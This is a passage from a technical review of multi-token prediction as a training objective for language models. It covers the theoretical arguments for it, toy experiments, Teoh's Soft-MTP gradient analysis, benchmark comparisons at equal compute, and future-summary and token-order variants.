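In principle, next-token prediction is enough, since a perfect next-token predictor already gives every possible continuation the right probability. Extra targets can only change what a limited model learns in a limited number of steps. In a section they label speculation, Gloeckle and colleagues give two arguments that extra targets improve what the model learns.

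One explanation is that multi-token prediction gives more weight to choice points, the tokens that decide what follows. In the sequence 3, 4, 5, A, B, C, every step is easy to predict except the one from 5 to A. Next-token prediction has one loss term for this step. With three-token prediction, the model predicts A from three positions (3, 4 and 5), B from two positions before A appears (4 and 5), and C from one (5). All six predictions depend on foreseeing A, whereas an easy step with no consequences gets three terms. When the model predicts n tokens at a time, a choice point gets n(n+1)/2 terms and an inconsequential step gets n, so with four tokens the choice point has 2.5 times the relative weight it has in next-token training. This should help when the model generates text by itself, because an error at a choice point spoils everything after it, while a wrong synonym does little harm.

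The other argument uses information theory. Let X be the next token and Y the one after it. The entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about X in bits, H(X|Y) is what remains of it once Y is known, and the mutual information I(X;Y) is the difference between them. Next-token prediction at this position deals with

H(X) = H(X|Y) + I(X;Y)

and two-token prediction with

H(X) + H(Y) = H(X|Y) + 2 I(X;Y) + H(Y|X).

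Gloeckle and colleagues leave out the last term because it appears again at the following position, where Y is the next token. The remaining terms match the first line, except that the mutual information counts twice. Suppose X is "big", "large", "small" or "little" with equal probability, and Y is "elephant" after the first two and "mouse" after the others. X then holds two bits, one for the size and one for the choice of synonym, and only the size affects Y. Two-token prediction counts the size bit twice and the synonym bit once, whereas next-token prediction counts them equally.

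Both arguments assume parallel heads, which most developers no longer use, and they are much weaker for sequential modules. A sequential module receives "big" before it predicts "elephant", so it doesn't have to predict the size in advance. Its lowest possible total loss is H(X) + H(Y|X), which counts the mutual information only once. Likewise, a module that receives A can easily predict B. The trunk may still have to prepare information that a one-layer module can't work out, but neither argument shows that it will.

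### Toy experiments

Gloeckle and colleagues tested whether extra targets help a model learn induction, which means continuing an earlier pattern. For example, if "AB" has appeared and "A" comes up again, the model should predict "B". They trained models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on children's stories. In 100 test stories, they replaced the characters' names with random two-token names, so that a model could predict a name's second token only by copying it from an earlier mention.

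Models with up to 30 million parameters copied far better when trained with two-token prediction than with next-token prediction, which in some cases produced almost no copying. The advantage was gone at 100 million parameters, and in larger models the extra target made results slightly worse. When Gloeckle and colleagues changed the training data to nine parts books and one part stories, models learned induction earlier with either method, and two-token prediction helped only the two smallest sizes. The extra target therefore seems to speed up the learning of a skill that larger models or better data would bring anyway, so it would improve efficiency only while the model still lacks that skill.

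In a second experiment, the model had to work out expressions with one to five operations on polynomials, with coefficients taken modulo 7. Multi-token prediction was more accurate at every level of difficulty. It was also more accurate on expressions with more operations than any in training, although accuracy there was low. Switching to multi-token prediction helped more than enlarging the model from 30 to 100 million parameters. Gloeckle and colleagues suspected that the heads teach a model to share computation between positions. To test this, they added blank "pause" tokens before the answer, which gave the model more room to do so. The advantage did not change, so the test was inconclusive.

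*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a path-finding task. The model receives a list of links between numbered nodes, an end node and a start node. Two five-node paths lead away from the start, and the model has to write out the one that reaches the end. Only the first step requires planning, because every later node has just one link onward. With next-token prediction, accuracy stayed at 50%, the rate for guessing, however much training data the model had, while two-token prediction with half a million examples gave 100% accuracy.

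Bachmann and Nagarajan had earlier attributed this kind of failure to a shortcut. In training, the model receives the correct path so far, so it can predict most nodes by following the only link and never learns to find the right first step. To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues built a tree that branches at every node, where the shortcut doesn't work. On this tree, next-token prediction improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. The gains vary a lot between tasks. On 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token prediction to 87.5% with seven-token prediction, but on the arithmetic game Countdown it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

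They also worked out what a small network learns. In one of their examples, the input is 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3. The first eight numbers are the links 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, and the last two give the end node, 0, and the start node, 3. The path is 3, 6, 0, so the next token should be 6. A two-layer network trained on two tokens solves this backwards:

- In the first layer, the final position copies the number just before it, which is the end node, 0. In the link 6→0, the position of the 0 copies the 6.
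- The second layer searches the links for the end node and picks up the 6 that the first layer has stored there.

The extra target makes this easy to learn because it is the end node, which always comes just before the final position, and the extra head can use the first layer's output directly. The gradient from that head therefore trains the first layer to copy the preceding number. With next-token prediction, the gradient reaches the first layer only through the second, which averages over all positions at the start of training. The correct answer is never the number just before the final position, so this gradient pushes the first layer away from copying that number. Huang and colleagues proved this for a simplified network, with some weights held fixed and the layers trained in turn, and found the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer network. They leave sequential modules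 as an open question.

### Signal and noise in the gradient

Teoh's analysis covers both designs. It starts from the fact that the model predicts most tokens more than once: an extra module predicts a token early, and the main output predicts the same token later, directly before it appears. Call the early prediction p, the later one q, and the token that actually occurs x, written as a list with a one for that token and zeros for the rest. The gradient for the extra module's scores is p − x, which splits into two parts:

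p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the second token occurs, so x = (0, 1, 0). Then

- p − q = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1)
- q − x = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1)
- p − x = (0.5, −0.7, 0.2)

On its own, the first part of the gradient would raise the first token's score in a training step and lower the other two, bringing the early prediction closer to the later one. The second part would lower the first token's score and raise the second's. The second part is much larger, so a step on the full gradient also lowers the first token's score and raises the second's.

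If the later prediction is accurate, that second part is pure noise. The first token then occurs 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%.

| Token that occurs | Probability | q − x |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Second | 0.2 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) |
| Third | 0.1 | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) |

The three rows average to exactly zero when weighted by these probabilities, but the remainder is large in any single case. Its average squared length is 0.46, compared with 0.06 for p − q.

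The split also holds for every parameter in the trunk and the extra modules, because backpropagation treats the two parts separately and adds the results. Teoh measured both parts in models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 31.5 billion tokens with three sequential modules. For each part, the signal is the squared length of the average gradient over 256 batches of text, and the noise is the variance around that average. The remainder made up about 80% of the gradient reaching the trunk from the extra modules, but its signal-to-noise ratio was 4.1 times lower than that of p − q in the smallest model and 4.6 times lower in the largest.

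It also seems to interfere with next-token prediction. When Teoh moved the trunk's hidden states a step along the p − q part, the next-token loss fell, but it rose after a step along the remainder. This is a rough test, since an actual training step changes parameters rather than hidden states and depends on the optimizer. The main experiments gave the extra losses a weight of 1.0, so the interference should be milder at DeepSeek's weights of 0.3 and 0.1.

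### Soft-MTP

Teoh's remedy, Soft-MTP, trains the trunk and the extra modules on p − q alone. The direct way would be to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from q, while holding q fixed, but this means storing two full sets of probabilities over the vocabulary. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, it trained 5.6% slower and used 21 gigabytes more memory than standard multi-token prediction.

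Soft-MTP gets the same gradient from calculations that training does anyway. The main output's loss already produces q − x at the later position. Before computing this loss, the program takes a frozen copy of the extra module's hidden state, subtracts the original, and adds the result to the main output's hidden state. This adds zero, so the prediction and the loss do not change. But in the backward pass, the frozen copy blocks the gradient, while the original lets it through with a minus sign. The extra module therefore receives −(q − x) in addition to its usual p − x, which sums to p − q. A scaling factor adjusts for the weight of the extra losses. The change takes one more line of code, and training speed stayed within 0.07% of the standard method.

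The trick requires the main output and the extra modules to share an output matrix, which still receives the ordinary gradient, p − x. This is useful because minimizing the divergence directly can lower it just by making the matrix ignore differences between the early and late hidden states. Teoh compared the matrices by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions they use. It was 496 after next-token training, 437 with Soft-MTP, 321 with direct minimization and 131 with standard multi-token prediction.

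Soft-MTP introduces a bias because, along with the noise, it removes the information in real text about where the main output is wrong. If the true probabilities in the example were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), standard training would on average pull the early prediction towards them, while Soft-MTP would pull it towards (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Teoh argues that this trade-off improves with scale, because the main output's errors shrink as models improve, while the randomness of text does not. The bias helps with drafting, since a draft is accepted only if it matches the main output. In Teoh's runs, Soft-MTP also reached a lower next-token loss than standard multi-token prediction at all four sizes.

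Soft-MTP should preserve most of the gradient that matters in the choice-point argument. In the sequence 3, 4, 5, A, B, C, the main output's prediction of A is uncertain, so the remainder there is large and dropping it removes mostly noise. Once A has appeared, the main output predicts B and C with near certainty, so q is almost equal to x for those tokens, and the early predictions of B and C keep nearly all of their gradient.

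## Whether multi-token prediction makes training more efficient

Multi-token prediction tends to improve programming scores in models with several billion parameters, but in most tests on smaller models it makes next-token prediction worse. Its extra modules add compute, and none of the comparisons below matches training FLOPs exactly, so some overstate the benefit.

### Program code

Gloeckle and colleagues provided the first large-scale evidence by training models of six sizes on at least 91 billion tokens of code. Each extra prediction head replaces a trunk layer, so the models compared at each size have the same number of parameters and need similar compute. The scores below are pass@1, the average percentage of problems a model solves in one attempt.

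| Parameters | MBPP, next-token | MBPP, four-token | HumanEval, next-token | HumanEval, four-token | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 22% |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 13% |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 12% |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 7% |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 | 9% |

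The four-token models are worse at the two smallest sizes and mostly better from 1.3 billion parameters up. At 13 billion, they lead by 4.5 points on MBPP and 1.7 points on HumanEval, though the HumanEval lead is only about three of 164 problems.

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of code to find the best number of tokens to predict at once. MBPP pass@1 was 30.0% with next-token prediction, 30.3% with two tokens, 33.8% with four, 31.9% with six and 30.7% with eight. HumanEval also peaked at four tokens, with 24.0% against 22.8% for next-token prediction, but this difference may be noise, because four-token models that differed only in the design of their heads scored from 20.9% to 24.0%. On APPS/Intro, a set of introductory programming problems, four-token prediction lowered pass@1 from 2.8% to 1.6%, while six-token prediction raised it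 to 3.5%.

One variant kept the whole trunk and added three layers for the heads. It scored 33.3% on MBPP, so the layers normally taken from the trunk for the heads do not seem to matter much at this size.

The advantage was smaller after longer training. After 1 trillion tokens, or four passes through the data, MBPP pass@1 was 40.7% with next-token prediction and 43.1% with four-token prediction. HumanEval pass@1 was practically the same, at 31.7% and 31.6%. With 100 attempts at each problem, the four-token model solved 86.2% of HumanEval and the next-token model solved 83.0%.

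These runs give a rough estimate of how much training the extra targets replace. Between 200 billion and 1 trillion tokens, the next-token model gained 10.7 points on MBPP. If its score rises linearly with the logarithm of the token count, it would match the four-token model's 33.8% after about 350 billion tokens, 1.8 times as many as that model needed. Allowing for the 7% longer training time lowers the multiplier to about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 on HumanEval and less than 1 on APPS/Intro. At 1 trillion tokens, it gives about 1.3 on MBPP and 0.9 on HumanEval. Each estimate depends on a line through only two runs, so the exact values are unreliable, but the multiplier clearly varies between tests and seems to fall with longer training.

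### Bytes and natural language

The largest gain came from models that read bytes instead of tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 314 billion bytes of code, or about 116 billion tokens. Predicting eight bytes at a time instead of one raised MBPP pass@1 from 19.3% to 32.3% and HumanEval pass@1 from 18.1% to 21.8%. Predicting 32 bytes at a time lowered the MBPP score to 23.0%. Eight bytes of this code correspond to about three tokens, so the best distance to look ahead was similar for byte and token models.

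This result does not make training on bytes efficient. The eight-byte model beat the ordinary next-token model on MBPP with less text, but it scored slightly lower on HumanEval and processed 314 billion positions instead of 200 billion, so its trunk used over 50% more compute. The result more likely means that next-byte prediction is a poor training task, because most bytes are easy to guess from the few before them, and that the extra targets make up for much of this.

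On natural language, the results were mixed. After 200 billion tokens, a two-token model with 7 billion parameters matched next-token prediction on the average of six standard tests, and a four-token model was slightly worse. Gloeckle and colleagues argue that such tests, which are mostly multiple-choice, are a poor measure of how well a model writes. They also fine-tuned the models to write summaries and measured the overlap with reference summaries on a scale of 0 to 100. Two-token prediction raised the average over eight datasets by 0.51 points, from 26.23 to 26.74. This was 60% of what the next-token model gained from another 300 billion tokens of pre-training. After 500 billion tokens, the advantage had shrunk to 0.28 points.

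On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the two-token model was clearly ahead after 200 billion tokens but behind after 500 billion, and the four-token model was behind at both points. Gloeckle and colleagues think the extra targets help a model learn to reason in steps from limited data but hinder it once it has learned this. Their toy experiment on copying names showed the same pattern.

### Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters

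Later tests mostly confirm that the method fails on small models. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters on 1.7 billion tokens of varied text. Some models predicted the same number of tokens throughout training. Others followed a "reverse curriculum", which starts with all the heads and drops one at regular intervals until only next-token prediction remains. The table gives bits per byte (lower is better) for models whose heads used layers taken from the trunk.

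| | 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Two tokens throughout | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Four tokens throughout | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Two tokens, reverse curriculum | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Four tokens, reverse curriculum | 1.12 | 1.06 |

Adding more targets made the models worse, and dropping the extra targets during training recovered most of the lost performance. Models that kept the whole trunk and had a separate output matrix for each extra token did no better, although they had more parameters.

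The damage was greatest for relations between neighbouring words. On the BLiMP grammar test, constant four-token prediction lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement by about eight points at both model sizes. Accuracy on matching pronouns to the nouns they refer to, which are often further apart, fell by 2.6 points in the smaller model and 0.5 in the larger one.

These models were trained on about one token per parameter or less, far below the usual 20, and all used the same learning rate. Aynetdinov and Akbik also trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Perplexity was 47 with next-token prediction, 50 with the reverse curriculum and 57 with constant four-token prediction, so longer training did not change the ranking.

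Byte-level models were again the exception. With a reverse curriculum that started from four bytes, they reached 1.12 and 1.06 bits per byte at the two sizes, compared with 1.14 and 1.07 for next-byte prediction. A byte-level model has only a few hundred possible outputs, so the extra output matrices add almost no compute and the comparison is at nearly equal compute. The improvement of 1 to 2% is small but well above the variation between seeds that Meister measured in token-based models.

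With repeated seeds, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, compared next-token prediction with three forms of multi-token prediction in models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. They set the amount of training text according to the number of parameters, so the multi-token models saw 12 to 21% more tokens. All three were still worse:

| | Bits per byte | Average over 22 tasks |
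|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.751 | 40.4% |
| Parallel heads with one linear layer | 0.764 | 39.9% |
| Parallel heads with a transformer layer | 0.776 | 39.3% |
| Sequential modules | 0.817 | 35.8% |

The sequential models varied a lot between seeds. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 for next-token prediction. Their very poor average is more likely due to unstable training than to the design itself, since Teoh found a much smaller penalty with sequential modules at a similar size.

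Czinczoll and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict later tokens from each model's hidden states. The multi-token models' hidden states generally contained more information about tokens further ahead but predicted the next token less well. A small model seems to have too little capacity for both. Multi-token prediction still helped on some tasks. On the arithmetic game Countdown, accuracy rose from 46.4% with next-token prediction to between 55% and 59% with the best version of each multi-token design.

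*KORMo* (2025), a report on a 10.8-billion-parameter Korean-English model, describes a test of DeepSeek's design at 1.3 billion parameters. After 60 billion tokens of English text, the average over nine scores was 43.4% with next-token prediction and 41.4% with multi-token prediction, so the developers kept next-token prediction for the full model. Individual scores changed much more. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 65.2% to 49.1%. On the multiple-choice tests HellaSwag and RACE, it fell to 29.6% and 26.5%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. This is weak evidence against multi-token prediction, because no other experiment at this size found such a collapse, which suggests that the settings were unsuitable. The description of the experiment doesn't give the weight of the extra loss or the number of extra tokens predicted.

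Teoh notes that two public training projects have had better results with small models. In Modded-NanoGPT, participants try to train a small model to a fixed loss in the shortest time, and they adopted multi-token prediction in one of their many revisions. That time includes making the extra predictions. NanoGPT Slowrun instead fixes the amount of data and allows unlimited compute, so the extra computation does not count against the method. Careful tuning may therefore avoid some of the poor results that researchers found with standard settings.

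### Adding the targets late

The reverse curriculum works better than constant multi-token prediction, which suggests that the extra targets do the least harm early in training. Experiments that add them to a finished model also support this. Gloeckle and colleagues continued training Llama 2 on 200 billion tokens of code. With next-token prediction, it reached 39.6% on MBPP and 31.4% on HumanEval. Four-token prediction with heads made from existing layers gave 38.3% and 27.9%. Adding three new layers raised the MBPP score to 42.5%, but the HumanEval score was 28.7%, still below that of next-token prediction.

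Cui, Shi and colleagues (*AdaMTP*, 2026) fine-tuned three released models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Over eight tests, the models scored an average of 0.4 to 1.3 points lower with standard multi-token prediction than with next-token prediction. The main fine-tuning stage used only 10,000 examples, so this is little evidence about pre-training. It does show that a model large enough to benefit from multi-token prediction when trained from scratch will not necessarily benefit when the extra targets are added after pre-training.

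### DeepSeek's tests on larger models

DeepSeek tested its single extra module on two sizes of mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. At each size, it trained one model with the module and one without, keeping the data and the rest of the architecture the same. The smaller models each had 15.7 billion parameters in total and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The larger models each had 228.7 billion and trained on 540 billion tokens. DeepSeek removed the module before evaluating the models.

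| | Smaller, next-token | Smaller, with module | Larger, next-token | Larger, with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| HumanEval | 20.7% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 53.7% |
| GSM8K | 25.4% | 31.4% | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 50.0% | 53.3% | 67.5% | 66.6% |

The module had no measurable effect on bits per byte, whereas in small models it had a clear penalty. Most task scores rose, especially in programming. The models were trained on equal amounts of data, so those with the module used more compute, but only modestly more at this scale. In DeepSeek-V3 itself, which has 61 layers, hidden states of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of about 129,000, one module adds roughly 4% to the compute per token. Training the baseline for 4% longer would be very unlikely to raise its HumanEval score by nine points.

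These results are the best evidence that multi-token prediction can improve training at large scale, but they come from one run per model, and programming scores can vary by several points between seeds. The gain also can't be expressed as a single compute multiplier, because bits per byte did not change. The multiplier would be slightly below 1 for the loss and well above 1 for HumanEval.

### The result at equal compute

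Teoh reports enough about compute use to estimate how the models would compare at equal compute. The models in the table have 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 31.5 billion tokens. The multi-token versions have three sequential modules, each with about 3% as many parameters as the trunk. Soft-MTP is Teoh's variant that removes the noisy part of the gradient.

| | Next-token | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
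|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on educational web text | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 17.50 | 18.16 | 17.49 |
| Average accuracy on eight tasks | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| HumanEval, 64 attempts | 39.0% | 40.9% | 43.9% |
| MBPP, 64 attempts | 58.8% | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| GSM8K | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| MATH-500 | 24.8% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
| Billion FLOPs per training token | 8.16 | 10.28 | 10.28 |

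The programming and mathematics scores come from fine-tuned models. Teoh discarded the modules, then fine-tuned each model with next-token prediction alone, on 21 billion tokens of Python code or 4.2 billion tokens of mathematics.

On web text of the kind used in training, both multi-token methods have a higher perplexity than next-token prediction, even though they used 26% more compute. With that much compute, the next-token model could have trained on about 39.7 billion tokens instead of 31.5 billion and improved further. The compute multiplier for this loss must therefore be below 8.16/10.28, or 0.79. The final loss of standard multi-token prediction is also 1.3% higher than the next-token model's. Using the exponent of 0.05 that Qiu and colleagues cite, the next-token model could reach that higher loss with about 22% less compute than it used, which lowers the multiplier to roughly 0.6.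 For Soft-MTP, the multiplier is about 0.7. The results are similar when measured by training time, since training ran about 21% slower with either method.

The fine-tuned models are harder to judge. Fine-tuning took the same compute for all of them, so the multi-token code models used about 16% more compute in total than the next-token model. Teoh did not train a next-token model for longer to match this. In the code experiments of Gloeckle and colleagues, training on 26% more tokens would have added about three points on HumanEval with 100 attempts, assuming scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the token count. A similar gain here would more than cancel the 1.8-point advantage of standard multi-token prediction, but not the 4.9-point advantage of Soft-MTP. The gain would probably be smaller, because the extra pre-training text would be web pages rather than code. Soft-MTP may therefore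 still help with programming at equal compute, but the evidence for standard multi-token prediction is very weak.

The differences may also be due to chance. Teoh reports one value for each method, without the variation between seeds, and uses the best of ten sampling temperatures for each programming score. An advantage of 1.8 points on HumanEval amounts to three problems. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, standard multi-token prediction gets eight fewer right than next-token prediction, and Soft-MTP gets one more.

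The penalty shrinks as the models grow. At 167 million parameters, the loss on web text was 0.048 nats per token higher with standard multi-token prediction than with next-token prediction, and at 1.2 billion it was 0.030 higher. For Soft-MTP, the gap fell from 0.046 to 0.016. If that trend continued, Soft-MTP would match next-token prediction at three to four billion parameters, though it would still use more compute per token. Four sizes are not many to extrapolate from, and because all of them trained on the same number of tokens, the larger models had fewer training tokens per parameter.

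Teoh's setup is also less favourable to multi-token prediction than DeepSeek-V3's, because it uses three modules and puts a heavy weight on the extra losses. In a separate test of a model with 332 million parameters, lowering the weight improved next-token prediction. The multipliers of 0.6 and 0.7 therefore do not apply to large models with a single, lightly weighted module.

### Why laboratories use it

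Teoh says laboratories use multi-token prediction in recent models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, because it improves results on tasks and, more importantly, speeds up generation. To support the claim that it gives better results than next-token prediction alone, Teoh cites work by DeepSeek, MiniMax and NVIDIA, as well as by Gloeckle and colleagues.

The 1.8-fold speedup in DeepSeek-V3 required only about 4% more pre-training compute. Even Teoh's small models, which accepted an average of 1.67 out of three drafted tokens, generated text about 1.7 times as fast. Drafting tokens saves time rather than FLOPs, because the model also has to process the drafts it rejects.

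Faster generation can also shorten training. After pre-training, many developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large numbers of answers and learns from how well they score. Teoh notes that generating these answers is often the main bottleneck. Extra modules can therefore reduce the total time needed to develop a model even if they slow pre-training and don't improve the trunk.

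Some developers train the modules further purely for drafting. After pre-training Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA added a stage called MTP Boosting, which trains the modules to match the main output's predictions.

DeepSeek replaced multi-token prediction with DSpark in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which also suggests that it had used multi-token prediction mainly for generation. DSpark is added only after pre-training, so it cannot improve what the trunk learns then. If DeepSeek had still seen a large benefit for the trunk, it could have kept the extra targets in pre-training and used DSpark for drafting. The benefit may have become too small to justify the extra complexity, but a decision about one model is only indirect evidence of that.

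## Predicting a summary of the coming text

Teoh found that most of the gradient from extra prediction modules reflects the randomness of the text. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) gave a 16-million-parameter model 16 heads in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, and each head's loss was higher and fell more slowly than the previous head's. Several groups have therefore tried easier targets, such as which words will appear soon, their order, or a vector that summarizes them.

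### Which words are coming

Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, call their approach future summary prediction. In its simplest form, one extra head predicts which tokens will occur in a window of 12 or 100 tokens, ignoring their order. In "So long and thanks for all the fish", the main output at "thanks" predicts "for" as usual. The extra head's target is one for "all", "the" and "fish" and zero for every other token in the vocabulary. The loss adds up the errors in these yes-or-no predictions, weighting distinctive tokens such as "fish" more heavily than common ones such as "the". A longer window needs no additional heads. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* also uses an unordered target, but merges the input tokens as well.

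A long window helps in the path-finding task from the experiments on planning. With two paths of length eight, next-token prediction found the right path 45% of the time, and multi-token prediction with four extra heads found it 48% of the time. Training with the bag-of-words target reached 100%, because the target covers the whole path.

The drawback is that much of the coming text may be unrelated to the current position. Mahajan and colleagues tested this with sequences made of independent groups, each listing three "children" and then their "parent". The bag-of-words target sped up learning when there were few groups but not when there were more than six, because most words in the bag then came from groups the model could not predict.

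### A summary from a model that reads backwards

To filter out the irrelevant words, Mahajan and colleagues first train a second model on the same text to predict each token from the text after it. At "thanks", the target for the forward model's extra head is the hidden state from which this reverse model predicts "for" after processing "fish", "the" and "all". This state should keep what the later text reveals about the next token and drop the rest. The extra head learns to match it by minimizing the squared distance. In the test with independent groups, this target sped up learning regardless of the number of groups.

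The reverse model is as large as the forward model and trains for as many steps, so the method roughly doubles training compute. Mahajan and colleagues leave the extra compute out of their comparisons. They argue that developers usually treat the compute for training such a teacher model as a one-time overhead, and that text is now scarcer than compute.

The largest models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 1 trillion tokens. Both multi-token versions have one extra module. In the mathematics and programming scores, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

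| | Next-token | Parallel multi-token | Sequential multi-token | Bag of words, 12 tokens | Reverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.8% | 73.6% | 61.7% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1% | 55.2% | 42.6% | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| GSM8K | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.4% | 69.9% | 70.5% |
| MATH | 34.2% | 30.9% | 33.5% | 33.1% | 35.1% |
| MBPP | 65.7% | 67.2% | 67.8% | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8% | 54.1% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 54.1% |
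| Average | 57.4% | 58.1% | 54.8% | 58.4% | 60.1% |

The reverse model's summary gives the best average, 2.7 points above next-token prediction. With a window of 100 tokens, the bag-of-words average drops to 55.6%, mainly because of lower scores on the two ARC tests. The scores are averages over three seeds, but most of the ARC scores have a standard error of zero, so the seeds almost certainly changed the evaluation and not the training.

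At equal compute, the reverse model probably loses its advantage. Mahajan and colleagues also trained 3-billion-parameter models on 250 billion tokens, using about an eleventh of the compute of the larger models. From the smaller size to the larger, the next-token model gained an average of 5.5 points per doubling of compute on the four mathematics and programming tests. Adding the reverse model's summary about doubled the compute but raised the same scores by an average of only 2.2 points. This comparison is rough because the two sizes differed in learning rate and context length, and gains may slow at higher scores.

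The method did not reduce the 8-billion-parameter model's loss either. Its loss per token on two held-out text collections was 1.363 and 0.937 nats, compared with 1.354 and 0.933 for next-token prediction.

The case for future summaries is stronger when text is scarce. Mahajan and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens repeated 20 times, and every method that looked ahead had a higher average score than next-token prediction. In the 3-billion-parameter models, these methods also had a lower held-out loss than next-token prediction once the supply of distinct text fell to about 12.5 billion tokens. Mahajan and colleagues did not test the alternative of spending the reverse model's compute on a larger next-token model.

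Czinczoll and colleagues independently tested the method on smaller models, with about 1.5 billion parameters, and found little benefit. They got 0.753 bits per byte with the reverse model's summary and 0.751 with next-token prediction. On Countdown, accuracy with the summary was 39%, 18% and 48% in three runs, against an average of 46% for next-token prediction. The summary did help with programming. After some pre-training on Python code and fine-tuning on MBPP, the model trained with the summary solved 15.6% of problems within five attempts, compared with 11.4% for next-token prediction.

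### The order of the coming tokens

Token order prediction, which Zuhri and colleagues introduced, ranks upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. If a token first appears d places ahead, within a window of W tokens, its target score is W − d. Tokens that do not appear in the window have a score of minus infinity. At "thanks", with a window of four, the scores are:

| | for | all | the | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
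| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight after softmax | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

A second output matrix produces the model's own scores. The training loss is the ordinary next-token loss plus the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights.

Zuhri and colleagues set the window to the full length of the sequence, but the formula gives nearly all the weight to the next few tokens. Each additional place ahead divides the weight by *e*, so unless tokens repeat, those more than five places ahead together get less than 1% of it. This probably explains why windows from 4 to 4,096 tokens gave similar results in their smallest models.

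Predicting the summary adds to the model only an output matrix, which developers can discard after training. With hidden states of D numbers and a vocabulary of V tokens, the matrix has DV parameters and takes 2DV FLOPs per token in the forward pass. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, D = 4,096 and V = 32,000, it adds about 2% to training compute.

Zuhri and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 104 billion tokens of educational web text. The multi-token models predicted four tokens and had three fewer trunk layers to keep parameter counts about equal. At 7 billion parameters, the average score over nine tests was 51.4% with token order prediction, 50.0% with next-token prediction, 49.2% with parallel heads and 48.6% with sequential modules. Over half of the gain over next-token prediction came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the score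 rose from 24.3% to 30.9%.

The average score of the next-token models rose by 5.4 points between 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, or about 2.8 points per doubling of compute. At that rate, the gain from token order prediction corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.4, or 1.2 without TriviaQA. These are rough figures from single runs, but the method would still be more efficient than next-token prediction after counting the compute used by its extra matrix.

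Results after further training on mathematics or code were mixed. At 7 billion parameters, token order prediction raised scores on GSM8K from 53.5% to 55.6% and on MBPP, with 64 attempts, from 49.2% to 54.0%. It lowered scores on MATH from 21.7% to 20.4% and on HumanEval from 42.7% to 41.8%. The sequential multi-token model scored only 7.5% on GSM8K, which Zuhri and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting, so outscoring it there is little evidence in favor of token order prediction.

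On a path-finding task with five paths of length five, token order prediction was 100% accurate, while no multi-token model exceeded 20%. But its ranking is a poor way to draft text. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 1.5 accepted tokens per pass, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for parallel heads and about 3 for sequential modules. A laboratory that wants extra modules mainly for faster generation would gain little from token order prediction.

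### The model's own hidden states

Czinczoll and colleagues' method, LightMTP, needs no reverse model. A small two-layer network uses the trunk's final hidden state to predict hidden states a few tokens ahead, taken from a layer two-thirds of the way up the trunk. One version predicts a single state, usually four tokens ahead, and another predicts all four. The loss measures the angle between the predicted and actual vectors. No gradient passes through the actual vector, so the model cannot lower the loss by directly changing its target. The network adds at most 1% to the parameter count and does not use the output matrix.

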